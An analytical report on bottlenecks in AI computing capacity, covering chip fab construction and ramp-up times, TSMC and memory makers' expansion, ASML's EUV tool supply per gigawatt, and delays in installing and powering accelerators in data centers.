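Fitting out the building can delay a project even if the shell is finished on time. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, an article from around 2022, says that too many recent projects had received mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems late, even when builders had ordered well in advance and suppliers had confirmed the orders.

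Next, crews move in hundreds of machines and connect each one to power, gases, water and exhaust. Engineers then qualify the production line by running test wafers to check that each machine does its step correctly, and then that complete chips work and keep working. Early wafers usually contain many bad dies, so the engineers find and fix the causes. The yield improves while the fab starts more wafers each week, until it reaches full output.

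This example uses invented but plausible times:

| Stage | Months | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, including the cleanroom | 24 | 24 |
| Machine installation | 9 | 33 |
| Ramp-up, including qualification and yield improvement | 9 | 42 |
| Production of the first accelerators at the full rate | 4 | 46 |
| Deployment in a data center | 3 | 49 |

The fab reaches full output after three and a half years, toward the short end of the three to five years that Wei's figures imply. Some of its chips will be running before month 49 because the fab produces wafers during the ramp-up.

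### How much time faster construction saves

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program can save no more than the time that part takes. Amdahl's law applies equally to a project whose stages follow one another:

new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that the improved stage takes, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. Construction takes 24 of the 49 months, so p is 0.49. If builders work twice as fast, s is 2 and the project takes 37 months, which is only 24% shorter.

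Halving construction again, to six months, saves only six more months. Even if construction took no time, the project would still take 25 months, just over half the original time.

A month saved in construction also adds more output than a month saved in the ramp-up. If construction finishes a month early and every later stage moves forward, the fab gains a full month of output. Shortening the ramp-up by a month gains less, because the fab is already producing wafers during that time. If output rises steadily from zero over nine months, the fab makes as much as it would in 4.5 months at the full rate. With an eight-month ramp-up followed by one month at the full rate, it would make 5 months' worth, a gain of half a month.

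Amdahl's law in this form assumes that each stage waits for the one before. In a real project, suppliers build the machines while the fab is still going up. Project managers therefore look for the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Installation can't start until both the cleanroom and the machines are ready:

total time = max(construction, machine delivery) + 9 + 9 + 4 + 3

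"Max" means the larger of the two numbers. The result of halving construction from 24 months to 12 depends on when the machines arrive:

| Machines arrive | Total with 24 months' construction | Total with 12 months' construction | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By month 12 | 49 | 37 | 12 |
| Month 18 | 49 | 43 | 6 |
| Month 24 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Month 30 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

If the machines arrive at month 18, the finished cleanroom stands empty for six months, and half of the time saved by building faster is lost. If they arrive at month 24 or later, building faster saves no time at all.

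An empty cleanroom can be useful to a company that hasn't decided how much to expand. If machines take 12 months to arrive, a company with a cleanroom ready needs 37 months from ordering them to running GPUs, compared with 49 if it starts with an empty site. It can therefore wait a year longer before committing to a demand forecast. Machines make up most of a fab's cost, so a company that builds the cleanroom early and then changes its mind loses only the smaller part. SK Hynix is following this approach with its new memory fabs.

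### Early output and permanent output

Opening a fab earlier provides a one-time gain in chips, while a larger fab makes more chips every year. Suppose a fab can make enough chips for 3 gigawatts a year. If it reaches full output six months early, it supplies chips for an extra 1.5 gigawatts. After that, its annual output is the same as it would have been on the original schedule.

The table compares this with a fab that is 50% larger but opens on the original date, January 2029. The comparison leaves out the ramp-up.

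| Total gigawatts supplied by the end of | Original plan | Six months earlier | 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2029 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 2031 | 9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

The early fab is ahead at first, but the larger one catches up within a year and then builds a growing lead. Treating the 1.5 gigawatts as an annual gain would overestimate the total by 3 gigawatts after three years.

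Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. An extra 1.5 gigawatts is 7.5% of that, for one year only. The gain would be smaller if memory, packaging or power weren't also ready six months early.

Faster construction can raise output permanently if it lets the same crews build more fabs. Suppose there are enough experienced crews to work on four fabs at a time. They finish two a year if each fab takes 24 months, and four a year if each takes 12. Halving the construction time therefore doubles the rate at which the industry adds capacity, provided the industry can also buy twice as many machines each year.

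### SK Hynix and Micron

At the start of 2026, SK Hynix planned to open its first fab at Yongin in February 2027, three months ahead of schedule, according to HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges*. The head of its American business said the fab would be very helpful but didn't say how much it would produce.

If Yongin eventually made enough DRAM for 3 gigawatts a year, opening three months early would add a one-time 0.75 gigawatts. At Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, that is about 128,000 wafers. SK Hynix would also have to get its machines three months earlier, because otherwise the cleanroom would sit empty until they arrived.

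Most of the extra memory would come well after February 2027. HotHardware reported that SK Hynix's M15X fab, which opened in 2025, would start making HBM wafers early in 2026. If it reaches full capacity at the end of 2026 as planned, that will be at least 12 months after it opened. At that pace, Yongin would reach full output in early 2028 at the soonest. The three months gained would add little memory in 2027, when buyers expect a severe shortage.

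Micron skipped most of the construction stage by buying an existing fab in Taiwan. In the example project, a finished building would cut the time from 49 months to 25. If Micron needed six months to clear out the old machines and adapt the rooms, the total would be 31 months, 18 months less than building from scratch. The new fabs Micron is building in the United States have to go through the whole sequence.

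Buying a fab doesn't add to the world's cleanroom space. The older chips the seller made there have to come from somewhere else, or their buyers go without. AI companies still gain, because the space will now produce the memory they need. But only a limited number of modern fabs have owners who are willing to sell.

### TSMC builds many fabs at once

TSMC has expanded its construction far more than either. At the Semicon Taiwan trade show on September 2, 2026, its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said the company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six in other countries (林, 2026, *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*). In the past it could manage only four or five at a time. But he said this was "still not enough to meet demand", as translated in TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026).

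Other reports give different numbers. Taipei Times (2026) counts 25 fabs and packaging plants, compared with five or six a year before, and calls this a fivefold acceleration. Accounts of TSMC's October call also differ, with 张 reporting nearly 25 projects and 郑 nearly 20 factories. The larger number may include expansions of existing plants.

Hou used "fivefold" to compare the number of fabs under construction at once, as the fuller quotation in Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026) shows. It doesn't mean that TSMC now finishes each fab in a fifth of the time. In April, Wei was still saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build.

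Applying Little's law to fabs instead of wafers gives a rough estimate of how many will be finished each year. If a fab takes two and a half years to build, having 19 under construction would mean finishing about 7.6 per year, compared with 1.8 when four or five were under construction. But if a shortage of crews stretched each project to four years, the same 19 would mean finishing fewer than five per year.

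These are long-run averages, and TSMC is still far from a steady state. In July, TSMC described the 13 Taiwanese plants as a program for "the next several years", so some of them have probably only just begun. New capacity has increased less so far. Borecraft says TSMC was building or converting nine fab phases (sections of a large fab, each with its own cleanroom) a year in 2025 and 2026, up from four or five. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) similarly reports that TSMC was doubling the pace of its advanced expansion, with five 2-nanometer fabs due to start ramping up in 2026.

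Demand grew in the meantime. Hou said TSMC's forecast of the machines it needed was 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level a quarter later and 1.9 times that level by July. Taipei Times presents this 90% increase as a rise in capital spending, which is probably a mistake, since the midpoint of TSMC's budget range rose only about 15% between January and July. TSMC may be ordering machines now that it will pay for in later years, or it may be unable to get as many as it wants.

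Capacity can't grow nearly that fast. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. If that means about 7%, finishing four times as many fabs of similar size each year would raise growth to roughly 28%. Advanced capacity should grow faster than total capacity because TSMC plans to devote most of its expansion to it. But fabs it started in 2026 will add little before 2028.

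Shorter projects also help TSMC by reducing how far ahead it has to forecast demand. Customers can revise their orders many times while TSMC builds one fab. If demand grew 30% a year, it would reach 2.5 times its starting level in the 42 months that the example fab needs to reach full output, but only 1.9 times if construction were 12 months shorter. At the September event, the chief executive of the chip designer MediaTek said his company had already asked TSMC and the packaging company ASE for more capacity from 2027 to 2029.

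### Taiwan and the United States

TSMC's own schedules suggest that it builds faster in Taiwan, but the dates don't all start from the same point:

| Fab | Counted from | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan (N2) | announcement | late 2025 | two years, by one account |
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new N3 fab | announcement, April 2026 | first half of 2027 | 9 to 14 months |
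| Tainan, Taiwan, second new N3 fab | announcement, October 2026 | first half of 2028 | 15 to 20 months |
| Arizona (N2) | start of construction, April 2025 | about 2029 | about four years |

The Kaohsiung figure comes from an unnamed industry source in 三立新聞網's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026), who credits the local government's help. The count probably starts too late, because TSMC first announced a Kaohsiung fab in 2021, for older processes, and changed the plan to N2 in 2023. The fab took about four years from the first announcement, similar to Arizona.

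The Tainan figures are too short to cover a whole project. TSMC is adding both fabs to a site where it already has land, utilities and staff, and it had probably started work on the first one before announcing it. Using an existing site saves time, but that doesn't mean the builders work faster.

The Arizona figure has the opposite problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC moves up 2nm production plans in Arizona*, TSMC originally expected production there by 2030 and has since moved the date up, probably by about a year. Part of the long wait may reflect TSMC's practice of starting each new process in Taiwan, close to its research staff, and faster construction wouldn't shorten that part.

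McKinsey gives reasons to expect slower construction in the United States. When the article appeared, nobody had built fabs there on a large scale for more than 20 years, so few builders had experience with them. Chip companies also had to compete with housing and other industries for workers such as electricians. Some of this has probably improved, and Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was more confident of making good progress.

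Better management can save some time. McKinsey describes a fab project that finished eight weeks sooner after the company set up a central team and digital platform to track progress and risks. For a fab whose output supports 3 gigawatts of GPUs a year, finishing eight weeks sooner is a one-time gain of nearly half a gigawatt. McKinsey also suggests assembling parts of the cleanroom elsewhere while crews work on the shell, instead of waiting for the shell to be finished.

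In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which will probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. Wei gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market. If TSMC started building one of the chip fabs in early 2027 and took four years, as with the N2 fabs, production would begin in 2031.

Faster construction can sometimes do little to bring production forward, as at TSMC's second Arizona fab. Construction was complete by April 2026, at least 15 months before volume production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC says this start date is earlier than planned, but its previous target, the second half of 2027, already included the third quarter.

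## Lithography machines

Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that machines were due to start moving into TSMC's finished second Arizona fab only in the fourth quarter of 2026. EUV tools are among the hardest machines to get. Patel expects ASML, the only company that makes them, to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

### EUV tools per gigawatt

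In each pass, an EUV tool projects a pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, one small rectangle at a time, until it has covered the whole surface. Other machines then etch the wafer and add material before the next pass. An N3 wafer has about 70 printed layers. About 20 of them need EUV, and older kinds of lithography machine print the rest.

Patel uses these numbers to estimate how many tools it takes to supply one gigawatt of Rubin systems a year:

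55,000 N3 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The 5-nanometer chips and the memory add about 900,000 passes, bringing the total to roughly 2 million. Patel doesn't break down the 900,000. If each of the 6,000 5-nanometer wafers takes about 15 passes, they account for 90,000, which leaves nearly five passes for each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers.

Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

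75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = about 591,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those tools can supply the chips for another gigawatt every year they run.

Some of these assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change to one assumption | Tools per gigawatt a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| 10% fewer N3 wafers per gigawatt, from better yields | 3.2 |
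| 25 EUV passes per N3 wafer | 3.8 |
| Half as many passes for memory and other chips | 2.6 |
| 50% more passes for memory and other chips | 4.1 |
| Tools run 80% of the time | 3.8 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 |
| 260 wafers an hour | 1.0 |

The number of wafers per hour has the largest effect. The last row is ASML's rating for a new model, the NXE:3800F, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Fabs get less than the rated speed because they often use more light per exposure than the rating assumes, and tools sometimes sit idle for lack of wafers. Many of the tools in use are also older and slower. A gap of more than three to one is still large, even allowing for these differences.

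Forecasts of TSMC's 2027 expansion allow a rough check. If N2 capacity doubles from about 90,000 wafers a month and N3 capacity grows by 50,000, TSMC will need 28 to 34 million more passes a year, at 20 passes a wafer. The lower figure allows for EUV tools that may already be in the fab TSMC is converting to N3. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC wants about 45 EUV tools in 2027, so each would need to process 80 to 95 wafers an hour. That is much closer to Patel's 75 than to 260, though the bank may have started from similar assumptions.

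The memory figure is likely to rise. ASML says DRAM makers are replacing several passes on older machines with a single EUV pass. Each additional EUV layer in DRAM adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt, or about 0.3 tools.

### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

In March 2026, Patel estimated that the world had 250 to 300 EUV tools and that ASML would deliver about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to just over 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to about 700 tools by the end of the decade. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, they could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

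This ceiling assumes that every EUV tool in the world is used for AI chips, which Patel says won't happen. If AI got 60% of the tools' time, the limit would be 120 gigawatts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about 180 tools, a quarter of the total.

The date is also slightly too early. A tool that ASML delivers in late 2030 can't help make that year's chips, so the fleet would reach the 200-gigawatt rate in 2031 at the earliest. That rate would also require about 920,000 N3 wafers a month, five times the capacity reported for late 2026, and far more memory and packaging than the industry has.

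AI computing can still grow faster than the number of tools for several years by taking a larger share of them. At Rubin's ratio, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 take about 70 tools, or roughly a quarter of those that existed in March. If AI's share rose to 60% of 700 tools by 2030, AI would have 420, six times as many, while the total would have grown only about two and a half times. Some of that shift would be slow, because a tool in a DRAM fab can't readily switch to printing GPU dies.

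### Why extra deliveries act slowly

EUV tools last for many years, so one year's deliveries are a small part of the fleet. Suppose 370 tools exist at the end of 2026, the top of Patel's range, and ASML is due to deliver 80 a year. The table shows what happens if it delivers 160 a year instead:

| | Fleet with 80 a year | Fleet with 160 a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 450 | 530 | 18% |
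| End of year 2 | 530 | 690 | 30% |
| End of year 3 | 610 | 850 | 39% |
| End of year 4 | 690 | 1,010 | 46% |

Doubling deliveries of lithography machines raises the fleet by only 18% after a year. Wafer output during that year rises by less, because the machines arrive gradually. If they arrive evenly through the year, the average fleet is about 10% larger, and installation time reduces the gain further.

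Output would also respond slowly to a cut in deliveries. If ASML delivered no tools for a year, chipmakers would still have the 370 they started with and could continue producing at the existing rate.

### What limits ASML

ASML builds each tool from four main parts, and Patel says the supply chain for each part is slow to expand. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The source drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, which makes the tin give off EUV light.

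Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the tool directs it with mirrors. Each tool has about 18 by Patel's count, and the German company Zeiss is the most important supplier. A small error in a mirror's shape or in one of its many thin coatings can make the mirror useless. ASML needs nearly 1,200 mirrors a year to build 65 tools, and about 2,000 to build 110.

The other two parts are moving stages. One carries the mask, a stencil for the layer, and the other carries the wafer. They move in opposite directions and accelerate at up to nine times gravity, yet each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometers.

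Patel thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand employees making these parts, all of them highly specialized. More money can't quickly replace their experience. ASML also depends on particular versions of Zeiss's optics. On ASML's July earnings call, finance chief Roger Dassen said the company would essentially use up the last optics for its older D model in 2026 (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). After that, it can build only newer models.

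Once a tool works in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles and tests it. Patel says this takes many months. Delivery comes more than a year after the order, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. A tool ordered in December 2026 will therefore probably arrive in 2028. If reassembly takes six months, accelerators containing its first chips won't ship until late that year.

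ASML has had less reason to expand than the value of its tools would suggest. The 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than it improved the tools, so most of the profit from an extra tool goes to other companies. ASML's suppliers also remember earlier busts and doubt the largest forecasts of AI demand. Dassen said in July that the shortage gives ASML more freedom on pricing, but that new prices will take time to have an effect because customers order far ahead.

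### ASML's expansion in 2026

ASML has found ways to build more tools in the space it already has. A few quarters before July 2026, a tool spent about 22 weeks in ASML's cleanrooms. Dassen told reporters that the company was working to cut this to 15 or 16. It plans to test less and to give production some cleanroom space that its research staff had used.

Little's law implies that cutting the build time from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 raises output by 38 to 47% if ASML keeps the same number of tools under construction. ASML has discussed two successive increases of 30%, which would raise output by 69%, more than shorter build times alone can provide. The extra production space could supply some of the rest. Zeiss and the other suppliers also have to deliver parts at the higher rate, or unfinished tools will wait in the cleanroom.

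In its July results, ASML (2026) gave figures for its standard EUV tools, which it calls low-NA. They differ somewhat from Patel's forecast in March:

| Tools delivered in | Patel, March | ASML, July |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | not given | about 110, under investigation |
| 2030 | just over 100 | not given |

If ASML delivers 110 tools in 2028, it will pass Patel's forecast for 2030. That forecast was probably too low, although ASML has not committed to the 2028 increase. *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026) calls the increase planned, while *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it possible, which is closer to ASML's wording. Dassen said in July that the company did not yet have orders for all 110 tools.

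ASML has been expanding quickly. In an interview transcript titled *ASML Holding NV*, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that 65 tools would be over 50% more than in 2025. By October, ASML was looking for ways to exceed its plans for 2028 and had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven. The campus is unlikely to add many tools before the last years of the decade.

Reaching 110 deliveries a year early raises the 2030 ceiling only modestly. If deliveries stay at 110 in 2029 and 2030, the world will have 730 to 780 tools instead of about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that is enough for 209 to 223 gigawatts a year. If deliveries instead grow 20% a year after 2028, the range is 229 to 243 gigawatts a year.

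### More wafers from each tool

Patel's ceiling doesn't account for faster tools, which could raise it more than extra deliveries do. If the average tool exposed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the same 700 tools could supply a third more, for a total of about 267 gigawatts.

The tools ASML ships in 2027 will be faster than its 2026 tools, because it will no longer build the D model. Dassen said the 2027 deliveries would therefore add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries did, rather than 30% more. Total EUV capacity won't grow by 45%, because that figure compares only the tools delivered each year. Adding another 65 tools to a starting total of 370 would make 435. The planned deliveries are equivalent to 94 tools of the 2026 mix, which would make the total 464, only 7% more than 435.

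Upgrades to existing tools reach the whole fleet at once. In a video interview about its July results, ASML (2026) says that many upgrades are mainly software, so they take little machine time and raise productivity immediately. An upgrade that let each of 370 tools expose 5% more wafers would add as much capacity as about 18 extra tools, nearly as many as the 20 added by ASML's 30% increase in deliveries for 2027. However, chipmakers can't repeat the same upgrade every year, and their older tools may not run the latest upgrades.

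Later models should be even faster. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, about twice the power that Patel gives for existing ones, and expects it to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031. A brighter source shortens each exposure but not the time the tool spends moving and aligning wafers, so doubling the power less than doubles output.

ASML also sells a high-NA version that prints finer patterns, and one pass on it can replace several on other tools. Intel uses it for some of its PC processors, but an analyst on the July call said TSMC considered it too expensive. ASML says the machine still has to mature before it saves customers money, so it is unlikely to relieve the shortage of standard tools soon.

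### TSMC's complaint and the other machines

On December 4, 2026, TSMC began building its fifth Arizona fab. Wei told customers at the ceremony that he had no more wafers for them and that they should press his equipment suppliers instead, because "they did not give us enough tools". He pointed out ASML's Fouquet, the head of Lam Research, and an executive from Applied Materials in the audience. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that the crowd laughed, but that Wei then said more seriously that deliveries were still falling short. ETTV America's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土* (2026) reported the same complaint that day.

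Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* that Wei had already listed equipment as one of several bottlenecks in June, along with power and chip capacity. By December he was giving equipment as the reason for the wafer shortage. That explanation also suits TSMC, since it directs customers' frustration away from the company.

Some of the shortage may come from TSMC's own caution. TSMC placed its orders for EUV tools arriving in December 2026 by the end of 2025. Its forecast of the machines it needed rose by 90% between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Suppliers with lead times of a year or more could not have met that increase by December, even if they had started expanding at once.

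*ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes TD Cowen's forecast that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV tools in 2027, compared with the 45 or so it wants. At Patel's rate, the seven missing tools could expose about 207,000 N3 wafers in a full year of operation, enough logic for nearly four gigawatts. TSMC would get that output only if it also had the floor space and all the other machines those wafers need.

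Applied Materials makes machines that deposit thin films, among other things, and Lam Research makes machines for etching and deposition. A wafer goes through these steps many times between one lithography pass and the next. A line with enough EUV tools but 10% too few etching machines will produce 10% fewer wafers. TechSpot says Applied Materials is reportedly working through a backlog of orders. Wei gave no figures for either company, so it isn't clear whether their machines are as scarce as ASML's. Their machines may be easier to replace, because other companies make similar ones, but a chipmaker still has to test a different machine at length before using it in production.

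ASML's older lithography machines could also run short. Its immersion machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water, print many of the 50 or so N3 layers that don't need EUV. ASML expected to ship about 130 of them in 2026, the same as in 2025, while its EUV deliveries grew by half. It now plans a 30% increase for 2027, the same as for EUV machines, and is investigating another 30% for 2028.

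### Space or machines

TSMC's shortage seems to have shifted from cleanroom space toward lithography machines during 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, cleanrooms were still the limit in March. In July, Fouquet said ASML had enough capacity to meet demand, though customers kept revising their requests. By October, he expected that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand". Wei's complaint came less than two months later.

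The months between construction and machine installation at TSMC's second Arizona fab fit this account but don't prove it, because TSMC may have needed some of that time to finish the cleanroom or connect utilities.

Cleanroom space probably still limits TSMC at some sites, and machines at others. TSMC is converting older production lines to N3, which it would have less reason to do if it had plenty of empty cleanrooms. More space will open in 2027. The first new N3 fab in Tainan should already be in production by September of that year, when machines are due to start moving into the third Arizona fab. By July 2026, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it could fill for 2027, so machines are likely to be TSMC's tighter limit from 2027 onward.

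Memory makers will probably reach that point later, because most of their new fabs open in late 2027 or 2028 and they have limited room for more machines until then. They will then need EUV tools while TSMC is filling the fabs it started in 2026. If ASML delivers 110 tools in 2028 and TSMC takes the same 43% share that TD Cowen expects in 2027, about 63 will be left for all the memory makers, Samsung's logic fabs and Intel.

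## Installing and powering the chips

After TSMC and its partners make an accelerator, someone still has to install it and supply it with power. A finished rack can sit idle for months for lack of a building, a power connection or a technician. These delays leave a lot of computing capacity unused because the industry's output is growing so fast that recent deliveries make up a large part of the total.

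### From the delivery truck to the first job

Server makers assemble and test the racks before shipping them. At the data center, technicians roll each rack into its row and connect it to the power supply and the building's cooling pipes. The floor has to be strong enough to hold nearly two tonnes per rack. The crew has to flush the pipes because debris can block the narrow channels in the metal plates that cool the chips. They also have to fill the pipes with coolant and check for leaks.

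Fiber-optic cables then link the rack to thousands of others. Engineers switch it on, install software and run demanding test jobs, first on single racks and then on the whole cluster. These tests reveal loose cables, weak optical links and GPUs that run slower than their neighbors.

*Counting Real AI Capacity* (Bajarin, 2026) counts fourteen steps between ordering a GPU and earning money from it, most of which have little to do with chips. A site can have its GPUs, transformers and substation in place and still earn nothing because the only crew that can certify the racks is busy elsewhere. If each step had a 95% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, there would be only a 49% chance that all fourteen were.

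Some cloud companies take six months to get GPUs working, according to Patel, while others are much faster. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in 2025 that installation took about three months. By late that year it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). New designs can take longer to install. Early in 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many of the first Blackwell racks for months after cloud companies received them.

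Faulty GPUs add to the work. Patel says about 15% of deployed Blackwells need a return or repair, though some only need unplugging and plugging back in. That is about 11 GPUs in a rack of 72, so nearly every rack probably needs some attention.

If 15% of Blackwells need a repair that takes a month, and the other GPUs keep working, repairs add only four or five days to the average installation time. If one bad GPU holds up its whole rack, repairs add about a month. The smaller figure is probably closer, because operators can often use the rest of a rack while they wait for a part. The 15% is not the share of Blackwells out of use at any time.

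### What a delay costs

Suppose the total number of accelerators ever shipped doubles every year, and each one starts running three months after it ships. The chips running today are then the ones that had shipped three months ago. For every 100 chips shipped by now, 84 had shipped by then, so 16% of all the chips ever made are waiting. In general:

share waiting = 1 − 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

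The share rises with the growth rate:

| Delay | Shipments double every year | Double every nine months | Triple every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 3 months | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| 6 months | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| 12 months | 50% | 60% | 67% |

The middle column uses Epoch AI's growth rate for the number of AI chips in data centers, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from a July 2026 newspaper article. Growth is faster when measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 by that measure.

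According to the same article, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The formula gives 15.2 million and 11.5 million. The match supports the growth rate but doesn't show which delay is right, and Epoch AI says detailed evidence on that is lacking. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, and estimates that 74% of the chips Meta owned were running at the end of 2025.

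Shortening the delay before chips start running increases the number in use without manufacturing more. If the number of chips doubles every year, cutting the delay from six months to three raises the share that are running from 71% to 84%, which is 19% more running chips. Achieving the same gain through manufacturing would require shipping about 38% more chips for a year, because only half of the running chips come from the latest year's shipments. If CoreWeave's "weeks" means about one month, cutting its delay from three months gave it about 12% more running chips.

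This gain lasts only as long as shipments keep growing. If shipments stopped, every chip would eventually be running with either delay. After cutting the delay from six months to three, the industry could gain at most another 19% by eliminating it entirely.

The typical delay can be misleading when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the example of two thirds of chips sitting in storage for a year while the rest start almost immediately. If the total number of chips doubles every year, 67% of them would be running. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give an estimate of only 50%.

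The formula assumes a steady installation time, but with too few powered buildings, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose customers receive 20 gigawatts of accelerators a year but open only 16 gigawatts of powered space. After one year, 4 gigawatts of accelerators are waiting, and after two years, 8. Additional chips would only add to the backlog, so their pass-through would be zero until enough new sites opened to clear it.

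### Announced, built, energized and running

Companies and news reports often call a project's planned size its capacity, long before it can run anything. Four stages are worth separating:

| Capacity | What exists | Where outsiders can find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | a plan, perhaps without land or power | press releases and permit applications |
| Built | a finished building with cooling equipment | satellite images |
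| Energized | a live electricity supply large enough for the chips | company and utility statements |
| Running | installed and tested chips, ready for work | mostly company statements |

Many announced projects don't open on time. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data center projects due that year, totaling 16 gigawatts. It expected 30 to 50% of them to open late or not at all (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). TechSpot reports that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction.

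BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* reports much more capacity under construction: 15.9 gigawatts in the United States and 23.1 worldwide. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because BloombergNEF's figures are not limited to projects due in 2026.

The satellite data company SynMax later estimated that about 40% of the AI data centers due in 2026 could be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny it.

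Patel's forecast that the United States would add 20 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026 may well be too high. If 30 to 50% of Sightline's 16 gigawatts were late, only 8 to 11 would open on time. Sightline may have missed extensions to existing sites, and some late projects from 2025 will have opened in 2026, but these would have to be large to make up the difference.

Epoch AI tracks what has been built at individual sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates a building's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units outside. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Cooling equipment shows how many chips a building could support, but the building may not be full. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them by assuming they arrived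 one quarter after sale, so its totals can't serve as independent evidence of that delay.

Company filings can also be unclear about what their capacity figures include. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity at its two Colossus data centers as of the end of March 2026. Epoch AI counts about 200,000 Hopper and 250,000 Blackwell GPUs there by April. These GPUs would draw about 0.83 gigawatts, including servers and networking, based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip. SpaceX's figure may also include power for cooling, which would explain the difference.

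### Power for a gigawatt of chips

Patel says the electricity supply has to be 20 to 30% larger than the IT load, because cooling, transmission and power conversion also use energy. Generators sometimes break down or need maintenance, so the operator of PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, plans for roughly another 20% in reserve. Applying both margins gives:

| IT capacity | Electricity supply needed | Generators needed, with reserve |
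|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.2–1.3 GW | 1.4–1.6 GW |
| 20 GW | 24–26 GW | 29–31 GW |
| 200 GW | 240–260 GW | 288–312 GW |

The last row is Patel's ceiling for annual chip production around 2030, so the industry would need that much new generation every year.

More efficient cooling allows a site to run more chips on the same power connection. Epoch AI assumes that at peak times, the largest cloud companies need 1.2 watts of total power for every watt of IT load, and other operators need 1.4. A site with 140 megawatts could support 100 megawatts of IT equipment at the worse ratio and 117 at the better one. If power is the bottleneck and chips are available, the better ratio would let the site run 17% more accelerators without a new power plant.

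### The dispute over power

Patel expects electricity supply to keep up, mainly because data centers can generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. He thinks this behind-the-meter power will provide about half of new capacity by the end of the decade.

Only three companies make the large gas turbines used in the most efficient power plants. Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment in total, which together have hundreds of gigawatts of data center orders. Their products include converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. Data centers can also use solar panels with batteries. When the interviewer said that parts for one turbine were sold out beyond 2030, Patel replied that there were many other, less efficient ways to make power.

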